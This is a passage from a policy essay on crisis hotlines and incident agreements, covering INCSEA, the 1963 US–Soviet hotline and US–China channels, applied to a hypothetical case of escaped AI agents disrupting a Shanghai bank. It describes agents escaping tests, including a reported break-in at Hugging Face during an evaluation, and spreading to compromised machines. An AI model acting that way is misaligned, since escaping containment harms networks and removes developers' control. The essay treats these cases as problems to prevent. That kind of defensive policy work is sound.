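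Swaine (2024) argues in *Avoiding the Abyss* that the agreements are also weak because they deal with routine encounters between military forces and do not involve the senior leaders who would make the main decisions in a crisis.

On AI accidents, the two countries' interests are closer to those of the two navies in 1972. Each has companies whose agents could escape and networks that the other's agents could damage, so either could be the accused or the victim. This applies only to accidents, because a government that uses AI agents for spying or sabotage will not want rules that expose them.

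### The proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement

The US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on INCSEA (Ruhl, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, 2024). Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed a version of it in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They were mainly concerned about military drones and robotic ships in disputed areas, where one side might not know whether anyone had ordered a machine to act as it did.

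Governments would agree on how autonomous military machines should behave when they met foreign forces. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre separately suggest marking machines to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain places. Outsiders could check whether a drone was following the rules by watching what it does, even though they cannot inspect its software.

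Some rules would not need a treaty. A government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if somebody fires on them first. If every government did the same and kept its word, no autonomous ship would start a fight.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that states would harm their own interests by breaking. One example is the ban on giving no quarter, or killing enemies who surrender, because an army that kills them gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. They also describe a rule that failed. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships assumed that the attacker would be on the surface. Submarines that surfaced to comply became easy targets, and states abandoned the rule for unrestricted submarine warfare.

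CNAS's 2024 report limits the proposal to what each side could verify. Observers can see a drone's position, movements, markings and radio broadcasts, but they cannot readily tell whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted, which state controls it, or what it will do under attack. The report recommends that the United States begin with a unilateral declaration, then seek small additions through the existing US–China maritime talks, and finally attempt a fuller agreement. Either side could suspend most of the rules at any time, which would make the agreement easier to sign but also easy to drop when it was most needed. According to War on the Rocks, exercises suggest that such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis.

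Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and gave INCSEA as an example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) has since repeated the proposal, again as a forum for sharing information about military systems.

### INCSEA's clauses applied to AI agents

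The agents in the Shanghai case belong to a private company and exist only as software, so the proposals for drones do not cover them. INCSEA's clauses are still a useful starting point for working out what rules for such agents would need to contain.

The navies of 1972 could identify each other's warships by their flags and hull numbers. AI agents would need some equivalent, such as a cryptographic signature that the developer attaches to their traffic. Anyone receiving the traffic could then look up the developer and reach an engineer on duty. With such a signature, Chinese responders might have found the company within minutes instead of six hours. But the agents were working from rented servers, so the hosting firm in Singapore would have had to attach the signature. The signature would also have disappeared if the agents had moved to machines they had broken into, and it would not have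 shown whether anyone ordered the attack.

At night, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other. CNAS recommends creating a way to indicate loss of control of uncrewed craft too. If AI agents escaped, the developer would have to send the warning, since nobody could rely on a message from the agents. The developer could list the accounts and servers in use and explain how to block them. The company in the Shanghai case could have sent such a warning to the bank at hour 10, without waiting for the US government. Its lawyers would probably have objected unless the law protected companies that gave such warnings.

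The rule on keeping clear could become a list of systems that agents must never access during a test, such as foreign banks, hospitals, power grids and military command networks. A company could comply most simply by testing agents without an internet connection.

INCSEA's ban on mock attacks is harder to apply to AI. A captain can watch another ship without aiming guns at it, but a spy who breaks into a network to copy files takes many of the same steps as a saboteur. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to give up those steps. Governments might still agree not to let their AI agents practise sabotage on each other's working systems, since the agents can rehearse on copies.

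Advance notice of tests would have given the Chinese responders something to check at hour 6. Ruhl suggests a related agreement, based partly on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement on nuclear accidents, under which governments could tell each other about major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. But a notice rule for tests would have to cover experiments that the developer believes are contained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company that expects its agents to stay inside a test environment sees no reason to warn anyone abroad about them. Notices would also reveal what companies were working on, and an attacker could time an operation to coincide with another party's announced test.

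Sealed notices would reduce both problems. Before each risky test, the company would write down its plan and give the other government only a hash, a short code computed from the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but it would no longer match the document if anyone changed a word. After an accident, the company could release the plan and prove it had existed beforehand. A government preparing a deliberate attack could register a false test plan as cover, but it would have to do so in advance and make the plan fit what its agents then did.

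Yearly reviews would probably be too infrequent, because AI models change within months. Engineers who can read the logs should attend, much as naval officers ran the INCSEA talks. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks of this kind modelled on the MMCA. Privacy would matter too. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two INCSEA reviews in the 1980s, on a Soviet admiral who admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. The admiral probably would not have done so in front of reporters.

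The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which Raynova summarises, contains a rule that fits the Shanghai case better than anything in INCSEA. A side that detects harmful interference with its military command networks may tell the other side, which must act quickly to stop the interference if it finds that its own forces are responsible. The victim does not have to decide first whether anyone meant to cause harm. In the Shanghai case, a similar rule would have obliged American officials to act on a call from Beijing at hour 6.

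### Private companies, hidden agents and broken rules

Navies can order their captains to follow INCSEA, but governments do not command AI companies in the same way. Pedrozo's objection about fishing boats and cargo ships would apply more strongly to AI, since private firms build most advanced agents. The international collision regulations bind private ships as well as warships, and each state enforces them on vessels that fly its flag. A state could similarly require AI companies to identify their agents, register tests and report escapes as a condition of operating. This would work less well for open-weight models, whose original developer may not know who is running them.

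Another objection is that a victim often cannot see an agent, let alone hail it. Horowitz and Scharre's point that outsiders can observe a machine's behaviour holds for a drone over the Black Sea, but an agent inside a bank's network may go unnoticed until payments fail. Such an agent is more like a submerged submarine, and INCSEA's negotiators left out rules on submarines following each other. Rules for AI would therefore have to rely less on what the victim can see and more on records kept by developers and hosting firms, which investigators could examine afterwards.

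The rules would apply to the people who build, test and host agents, so they could still help even if an agent outside human control ignored them. Those people decide whether a test has a connection to the internet, how closely somebody watches it and how soon they report an escape. Similarly, the Soviet admirals who worried about their young captains could not be sure that every captain would behave well, so they had reason to agree in advance on what counted as bad behaviour and how the two navies would discuss it.

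A government could also abuse the agreement by attacking deliberately and then reporting a loss of control. The rules should therefore require any government that reports a loss of control to help stop the agents at once, hand over the technical details needed to block them and preserve the developer's records. An attacker could comply, but only by ending its own operation early and explaining to the victim how it worked.

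## Building a line that carries messages reliably: the 1963 hotline

A government that has to report a loss of control must be able to get the report through in time. Washington and Moscow could not count on this during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because their messages went through embassies and ordinary telegraph offices. Ruhl quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that embassy staff could only pray their telegraph runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to Western Union. A long letter that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in English, and a second letter with tougher terms arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had Radio Moscow read out his letter to save time.

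Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested a direct line between the two leaders in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Talks stalled until the missile crisis showed how badly the leaders needed one. Their governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

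### What each part of the line protected against

The hotline used teleprinters, which typed out each message at the far end, not the red telephone shown in films. Schelling and others had first thought of a telephone, but planners feared that leaders on the phone would decide hastily or lose their tempers, and that interpreters would make mistakes. Teleprinters gave leaders time to choose their words and gave both sides the same written record.

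Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the line, Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side's translators could work from the exact words the other leader had approved. To make this possible, each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment in its own alphabet, with tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts.

The main route was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, and the memorandum required equipment at both ends for switching to it promptly. The backup proved sensible, since people digging along the route cut the cable more than once.

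Encryption kept the countries along the route, and anyone else who tapped the cable, from reading the messages. According to the Crypto Museum, the two governments used cipher machines from a Norwegian manufacturer that both could regard as neutral, so neither had to show the other its own cipher technology. The machines combined each message with random characters from a paper tape, and only a machine with the matching tape could recover the text. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and passed them to the other through an embassy, so neither sent the random characters over the line.

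Operators tested the line every hour with neutral texts. The first American test, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", contained every letter and digit, so a single faulty key would have shown up. Frequent tests reveal a broken circuit before anyone needs the line, and they keep the staff in practice. The Defense Department's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified paper for the White House, noted that the two teams worked together hourly and had developed a professional rapport.

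According to the same paper, the White House sent American messages to the military command centre in the Pentagon for transmission. Before transmitting a message, the duty officer there had to confirm with the White House Situation Room that the text was authentic and had the president's approval. A message of two or three sentences could still reach Moscow within five minutes. The United States had a second terminal near Fort Ritchie in Maryland, which staff tested monthly, and a third in the White House.

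The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a web page about the 1967 attack on the USS Liberty, says Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned only during that year's Arab-Israeli war that the hotline's American terminal was in the Pentagon. He then had the line extended to the White House. Until then, the two sides had used it mainly for New Year's greetings.

### Satellites, pictures and six code words

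In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one using the Intelsat system and the other the Soviet Molniya satellites. Neither depended on cables across other countries. The agreement's annex kept the original circuits running until both sides agreed to drop them, so an untested system did not replace a working one. By 1977 the line had four teleprinter circuits. One ran over two transatlantic cables to London, one over a single cable to Rome, and two by satellite.

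A 1984 agreement added facsimile, which let the two sides send maps and diagrams. A map can make clear in seconds where a ship or missile is, while a written description might not. The line now uses email.

A protocol that took effect in March 1977 also saved time. The two governments agreed in advance on the full text of six emergency messages, each with a short code, so the sender could transmit the code at once and add the details later.

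| Code | Meaning | What the receiver had to do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | Send such information as it thought necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Send relevant information urgently |
| ATOM 333 | Somebody or something is interfering with missile warning systems or their communications | Send relevant information urgently |
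| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear warhead has gone off course | Send such information as it thought necessary |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and want you to clarify it | Send relevant information urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we want to keep you from misreading our actions | Send such information as it thought necessary |

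Three of these codes are questions, and the protocol required the other side to answer them. The sender can use any of them without saying who was to blame. A code like ATOM 555 would have suited Beijing at hour 6 of the Shanghai case.

### June 1967: aircraft near the Egyptian coast

The hotline's first substantive use was on 5 June 1967, the day the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours began. President Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, exchanged 20 messages over the next six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

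On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off Egypt. The American fleet sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an American attack on Egypt. State Department records show fairly exactly what happened next (all times are Washington time).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Liberty reports that it is under attack |
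| 9:39 | The fleet commander authorises pilots to use force to defend the ship |
| 10:15 | A US official tells the Soviet embassy that aircraft are coming, solely to investigate; Washington does not yet know who attacked |
| 10:40 | The fleet commander recalls the aircraft |
| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives word from Tel Aviv that Israel attacked the ship by mistake |
| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message goes out; Moscow receives it at 11:24 |
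| 12:23 | Washington receives Kosygin's reply that he has passed the message to Egypt's President Nasser |

Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that day that the line existed partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the Situation Room that week and later said the message had made a big impression on the Russians.

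But Johnson's message was not quite true. He told Kosygin that investigation was the flight's "sole purpose". In his *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967) to two carriers, Admiral Martin had authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction as necessary", though only to protect the ship. The fleet had also recalled the aircraft 37 minutes before the message left Washington. The published records do not show whether Johnson knew either fact when he approved the text. No harm came of it, but a suspicious reader in Moscow who learned of the orders might have concluded that Johnson was lying. Officials reporting an AI accident would face the same risk, because a company's first account of what its agents are doing is likely to be wrong or out of date.

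Another exchange that week concerned misattribution. Egypt claimed that American aircraft had taken part in Israel's attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. On 6 June, Johnson objected in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* and reminded Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. The denial worked because the Soviets could check it. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so the Americans kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

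Even these careful written messages caused confusion. At the start of the war, American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message began that way, and Dobrynin later said the Russians had wondered whether the president was mocking them. Kosygin's reply about the Liberty referred to the ship as if its name were a type of ship.

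### When leaders used the line to threaten and protest

On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", "including military", unless Israel stopped within hours. Thompson checked that the word "military" was in the Russian original. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that Washington received the warning at 8:52, Johnson had a translation by 9:05, and his reply went out at 9:39. He made no threats in return, but he ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn east, knowing that Soviet submarines would notice. The fighting died down later that morning.

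Simon and Simon call the warning reckless and credit the calm outcome mainly to the Americans. They also suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's first message before the war began, to gain time for the Arab armies. The evidence is circumstantial, though it includes a report that Kosygin had inspected the equipment beforehand and said he might soon need it.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet general secretary, used the line on 23 October 1973, during the next Arab–Israeli war, to complain that Israel was violating the ceasefire. A note to Brezhnev's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) records that a first copy arrived at 12:36 p.m. and that Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m., saying he understood that the Egyptians had broken it. The two leaders had exchanged incompatible accounts of the same event within 34 minutes, but they could not use the line to establish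 which was right.

The most alarming Soviet message of that war reached Secretary of State Henry Kissinger through the Soviet embassy, not the hotline. In that letter, on 24 October, Brezhnev wrote that the Soviet Union might act alone in the Middle East. American forces went on worldwide alert that night. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, attributes Soviet behaviour to bad crisis management, whereas the Americans long saw the letter as part of an aggressive plan. Sending the letter by hotline would have changed how fast it arrived, but perhaps little else.

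In December 1979, President Carter used the line to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. UPI (1979) reported that a reply arrived early the next day. Minutes of the CPSU Politburo (1979), the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, show that the committee approved the reply, which rejected Carter's assessment entirely. In a later article, *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon count ten or perhaps twelve messages during Carter's presidency. They argue that the line had unwritten rules, such as using it only in emergencies and to look for a joint solution, and that Carter's repeated breaches led Brezhnev to break them too.

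A leader who receives complaints over the hotline may come to expect them and read the next message less carefully. But Moscow still answered Carter within about a day, even when it had nothing conciliatory to say. The disputes of 1973 and 1979 were about what each side's allies or armies should do, and faster messages could not resolve them. The Liberty message dealt with a simpler problem. Moscow might have misread a movement, and a few accurate sentences could help prevent that.

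### A lower-level line for routine messages

Most warnings do not need a president's attention. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one at the State Department in Washington and one at the defence ministry in Moscow. Duty officers there exchange notifications in fixed formats around the clock. For instance, they give at least 24 hours' notice of certain missile launches so that radar operators on the other side know what they are seeing. This keeps the leaders' hotline free for emergencies and gives the lower-level staff daily practice with real messages.

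Routine messages can also continue after relations worsen. In 2023, Russia suspended the New START arms treaty and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, but said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin extended this system to cyber incidents. They agreed that officials could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about attacks that seemed to come from the other country's territory. They also set up a direct voice line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council, and arranged for the two countries' computer emergency teams to exchange technical data.

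The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election. According to The Washington Post, the United States sent a message through the centres that reported malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems and warned Russia not to interfere. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, denying the accusation.

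The line itself worked, since Washington knew that its message had arrived. But the Americans already believed that the Russian government was responsible, so the message was as much a warning as a question. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Moscow would have handled a request for help with servers that nobody in its government controlled. A slow answer would also do more damage after an AI accident, because the agents might still be spreading.

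### Judging the line from partial records

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that Washington and Moscow used the hotline dozens of times, and quote Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's 1983 judgement that it was "invaluable in major crises". Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of its use during the Cold War. The figures may be compatible, because one episode could involve many messages. Both depend on what governments have released. The Defense Department noted in 1977 that presidents had chosen to keep their uses of the line secret, except those in 1967. Leaders may also be more willing to release exchanges that make them look sensible.

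Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the line because, as Ruhl points out, nobody can rerun history. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war and might have handled these crises safely through ambassadors.

The Liberty case allows an unusual, though partial, comparison because Washington sent similar information by two routes. It told the Soviet embassy at 10:15 and used the hotline at 11:17, but Kosygin first heard of the incident over the hotline, according to Simon and Simon. The hotline was therefore more than an hour faster that time. The hour may not have mattered, because the aircraft had already turned back.

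Speed also had a drawback, because the leaders could now reach each other faster than Moscow could instruct its own diplomats. On 6 June, while Kosygin and Johnson were exchanging messages, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations accepted a simple ceasefire, although Kosygin had been asking for an Israeli withdrawal as well. Thompson said the Americans would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause.

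### Choosing the parts of an AI line

Text suits an AI emergency even better than a nuclear one. Chinese responders at hour 6 would want to send account names, server addresses and extracts from logs, which nobody could dictate reliably over a telephone. A voice call would still help engineers work through a problem once both sides had the same data. The line should accept only plain text and simple images, opened on isolated machines, because an ordinary attachment from a rival government could carry malicious code. Machine translation would save most of the ten minutes that translators needed in 1977, but somebody should still check the original, as Thompson did.

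A sender also needs to know how far its message has got. The 1967 records show separately when a message reached the American terminal and when it reached the president, and an AI line could report both times automatically. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's suggestion that a junior official be able to acknowledge a message without formally replying. This might be particularly useful with Beijing, which has left several American calls unanswered during crises. Numbering the messages would also help, because a gap in the sequence would show that one was missing.

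Encryption alone does not stop forgery. In simplified form, the machines of 1963 turned each letter into a number and added a random number from a tape, which the receiving machine subtracted. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn nothing about the text. But an intruder who controlled the cable and correctly guessed that a message contained the words "we are not attacking" could alter it without the tape. Adding 3 to the encrypted T would make it decrypt as a W, and the receiver would read "we are now attacking".

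A digital signature prevents this. The sender's machine computes the signature from the whole message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. Changing one letter of the message makes the check fail. The two governments should exchange public keys in person, much as they once passed tapes through embassies, so that an intruder on the network cannot substitute a false key.

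A valid signature shows only that the message came from the right terminal. Somebody could use AI to imitate the national security adviser's voice and order the duty officer to send a false message, and the terminal would still sign it. The Pentagon's old rule of contacting the Situation Room before sending would catch this, provided the officer placed the call and used a separate line. An intruder inside the terminal would be harder to stop, but keeping the secret key in a device that signs only after two people approve the text would make the attack more difficult.

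The line must also keep working while AI agents are attacking networks, possibly including the telephone system. Having several routes helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two routes are each down for one hour in 100. If the failures are independent, both will be down for one hour in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from something the routes share, such as the same faulty software, both will be down for at least one hour in 1,000.

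A cable and a satellite link that use the same routers offer less protection than they seem to. Ruhl argues that a text-only channel is easier to protect. It also needs so little capacity that it could run over shortwave radio, using simple equipment with no internet connection. A short code like those in the 1977 protocol might get through even when a full message would not. Staff would have to test the backup routes as often as the main one, because an AI attack could leave only the backups working.

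## Getting the other government to answer: the US–China record

A hotline that passes every test is still useless in a crisis if nobody at the other end will talk. American officials have had this problem with China for more than 25 years. In Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, attributes it to a basic disagreement about what such lines are for, not to the equipment.

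### The lines and the 48-hour rule

In April 1998 the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, which they had begun to negotiate after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. Their defence ministries agreed on their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. Patterson writes in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that this followed years of talks. The line was first used operationally in May 2008, around the time of an earthquake in Sichuan, according to *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China* (Garamone, 2008). The two sides added video in 2015 and set up a separate hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

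The Defense Telephone Link is mostly a procedure for arranging calls. One capital asks the other for a conversation between two senior officials, who then speak over an encrypted line. Ordinary calls require 48 hours' notice, but under the crisis rules, which the USC US-China Institute has published, either side may ask for a call without notice. The other side should reply yes or no in writing within 24 hours, may offer a substitute if the right official is unavailable, and should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the request. Karson and Koh think the link is too slow for AI incidents because of the notice requirement, which applies only to ordinary calls.

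Suppose Beijing asked for a call at hour 6 of the Shanghai case. With ordinary notice, the two sides would speak at hour 54. Under the crisis rules they could speak at once, but Washington would have until hour 30 to say whether it would take the call. By then Washington would have known about the escaped agents for 16 hours. The crisis rules are also voluntary and cover military crises, so officials might first have to argue about whether a bank's payment failure counted as one.

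### Six attempts to get through

Freeman and McFarland compare what happened in six crises.

| Crisis | Who tried to reach whom | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton to President Jiang Zemin | Presidential link | Beijing declined the call at first; the two spoke on 14 May |
| April 2001: a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near Hainan | The US ambassador to the foreign ministry; President Bush to Jiang | Telephone | The ministry received the ambassador about 12 hours after the collision; Jiang did not take Bush's calls |
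| December 2016: a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | US forces to the Chinese ship | Radio; apparently not the Defense Telephone Link | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| October 2020: Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, to his Chinese counterpart | Defense Telephone Link | Milley got through and reassured him |
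| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to their counterparts | Military channels | Neither got through |
| February 2023: the United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Austin to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe | Defense Telephone Link | Wei refused the call |

The cybercrime line does not appear in accounts of the later crises, none of which concerned cybercrime.

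The Belgrade embassy bombing is the closest precedent for the Shanghai case, because the United States had done the damage, called it a mistake and was not believed. American officials said they had confused the embassy with a Yugoslav military supply office. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, reports that Chinese leaders believed the bombing was a plot by "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services. They wanted an official apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of its findings and severe punishment for those responsible.

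Clinton tried to reach Jiang on the presidential link on 9 May, the day after the bombing by Beijing time, but Jiang would not talk. Clinton apologised in public on 10 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'* reported that the Chinese ambassador came to the White House three days later with word that Jiang was ready. According to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Clinton promised an investigation and Jiang repeated China's demands. The call therefore did more to confirm that tension was easing than to ease it. Wu, a Chinese scholar, faults Washington for apologising slowly and Beijing for settling on a conspiracy before it had seen the evidence.

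At hour 14 of the Shanghai case, American officials would be in much the same position as Clinton, who could offer only regret and a promise to find out what had happened. Their one advantage would be that they could offer server addresses for Chinese engineers to check at once.

### The day nobody picked up

Accounts of how quickly China responded to the 2001 collision seem to conflict. The Pacific Forum policy brief *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*, by Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum, says China answered no calls for 24 hours. Other accounts say the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for a meeting.

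The two planes collided at 9:07 on a Sunday morning, according to *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, a memoir by Tang (2009), then China's foreign minister. In an oral history by The Wire China (2026), a news magazine, Prueher recalls that the foreign ministry was not answering its telephone, then urgently summoned him at about nine that night. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, put the meeting at seven in an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats. Wu also puts the delay at 12 hours, and Tang confirms that the meeting took place that day. The embassy's calls did go unanswered, but 24 hours is too long if it means the governments had no contact at all.

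China's leaders were silent for longer. Bush tried about 12 times over several days to reach Jiang, according to his memoir, as cited in a separate Wire China article. Karson and Koh say that calls on the presidential link went unanswered, but Morris and Marcrum say nobody used it. Bush may have called by another route.

Some of the reasons were mundane. Tang was changing planes in France, and most senior leaders were out of Beijing planting trees for Arbor Day. Johnson gathered that the ministry had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. Admiral Dennis Blair commanded American forces in the Pacific at the time. Some years later, Chinese participants at a seminar in Beijing told him that officials had not worked out what to do. The officials had also received five reports from Hainan, from the navy, the army, the governor and others, and no two agreed.

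Six hours after the collision, the US Pacific Command had still heard nothing from China, so it published a statement asking for the crew and plane back. In Wu's view, the public statement ruled out a quiet solution, and its demands struck Beijing as arrogant. The White House asked the CIA whether China had staged the collision to test a new president. Dennis Wilder, who ran the agency's China analysis, told The Wire China (2026) that his analysts thought one pilot had misjudged a manoeuvre. But he had trouble keeping the White House convinced that Beijing would release the crew, because nobody in Beijing was saying so.

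### Why Beijing does not answer

Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* takes its title from its first explanation. A driver who feels safe in a seatbelt may drive faster, and Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines similarly make American forces bolder near China's coast by reducing the risk that a collision will escalate. Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, came close to saying this in 2021 when, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), he said Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". After the balloon incident, the ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

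A second explanation is that Chinese strategists see a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would waste it. Morris and Marcrum quote the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, which advises commanders in a crisis to "attach great importance to the use of military coercion methods". The textbook also says it is wisest to prevent unfavourable crises from arising, which Morris and Marcrum say means, for Beijing, that the Americans should withdraw.

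Freeman and McFarland also point to how China's government makes decisions. Nobody may speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days, and a junior official who spoke sooner could face accusations of foreign influence. Wilder says his Chinese contacts describe it the same way: "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play." According to Tang's memoir, the central leadership set both the overall direction and the tactics in 2001, and the foreign ministry carried them out. American officials may also be calling people who can decide very little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* noted in 2014 that China's defence minister commands no forces and mainly handles foreign contacts.

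The last explanation is military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building up its ability to retaliate over reassurance, and wants to remain highly secretive.

These explanations fit different crises. Confusion among Chinese leaders explains the first day of the 2001 crisis well, when they had concluded that the collision was an accident but still said little. Displeasure seems to explain 2023 better than confusion does, because Beijing knew exactly what had happened to its balloon.

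The 2020 call is the most informative case because it worked. Chinese leaders thought an American attack might be coming, and they badly wanted to know what Milley could tell them about it. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the harm had already happened and the main remaining question was who should apologise. Pelosi's visit does not fit this pattern, since the danger still lay ahead. Perhaps Beijing wanted to keep Washington worried about what China would do.

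There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Most of the accounts come from Americans whose calls went unanswered, and unanswered calls are more newsworthy than answered ones. Not all Chinese experts agree with their defence ministry, and the Carnegie Endowment found that some value military exchanges with the United States. In 1996, before any hotline existed, Beijing privately assured Washington that its missile exercises near Taiwan would stay within limits, so it can evidently communicate in a crisis when it sees a reason to.

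### Which reasons apply to an AI accident

Beijing's complaint about speeders is much weaker when the problem is an AI accident, because American surveillance flights near China are deliberate, whereas nobody in Washington wants a company's AI agents inside a Chinese bank. But Chinese officials might still think that a hotline encourages American companies to run riskier tests, because the US government can always call and explain. If so, they could reasonably ask for rules on testing as well as a hotline.

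Staying silent is also a poor way to gain leverage while agents are still spreading, because they may reach the silent government's own networks next. Both governments seem to see this danger. Karson and Koh note that President Xi has called "technological loss of control" a concern, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They also report that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have made the Trump administration take the risks of advanced AI more seriously.

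While an AI agent is still running, an accident is more like the 2020 case than the balloon incident, because a call could still change what happens next. Once engineers have stopped the agent, the conversation will turn to fault and compensation, and Beijing may go quiet. Washington therefore has a reason to call early, with whatever technical facts it has. It would also have to avoid a repeat of what happened after the Belgrade embassy bombing. If Chinese leaders had already decided that the agents were an American weapon, they would have most of their old reasons not to answer.

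The need for a decision at the top also applies to AI emergencies, and may well matter more in them. After an attack on a bank, the bank, its regulator, the police and the security services might each send the leadership a report, and these might differ as much as the five from Hainan. The delay in 2001 did not make the collision any worse, but AI agents could do a great deal of damage in 12 hours.

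Military weakness matters less in AI incidents, since either country could be the victim. Wu Riqiang's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because a useful message about an incident may reveal which networks are vulnerable or what a laboratory was testing. American officials would hesitate to share that information too.

In all six crises Washington was trying to reach the Chinese side, so the record offers little evidence of how quickly American officials would answer Beijing at hour 6 of the Shanghai case. It is more useful for the reverse case, in which a Chinese company's agents disrupt a bank in New York and Beijing does not answer Washington's calls. American officials might take the silence as a sign of guilt, but an innocent Chinese government could easily be silent too. Suppose, for illustration, that they initially think it 50 per cent likely that Beijing ordered the attack,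 and that a guilty Beijing would ignore the first day's calls 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 80 per cent of the time. A day of silence should then raise their estimate only to 53 per cent.

### Making an answer more likely

Morris and Marcrum oppose another hotline because they think it would give false hope. They would rather Washington decide in advance what each US agency does in a crisis with China. Freeman and McFarland think hotlines are useful for routine contact and for repairing relations after a crisis, and they look for channels that Beijing would be less likely to cut off.

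Ruhl's text line with receipts requires very little of the Chinese system. A duty officer who confirms that a message has arrived takes no position, so the leadership does not have to agree on one first. Wu's criticism of the Chinese foreign ministry in 2001 supports the same approach. The ministry could have taken the embassy's calls, said how the crew were and set up a contact before settling its official position.

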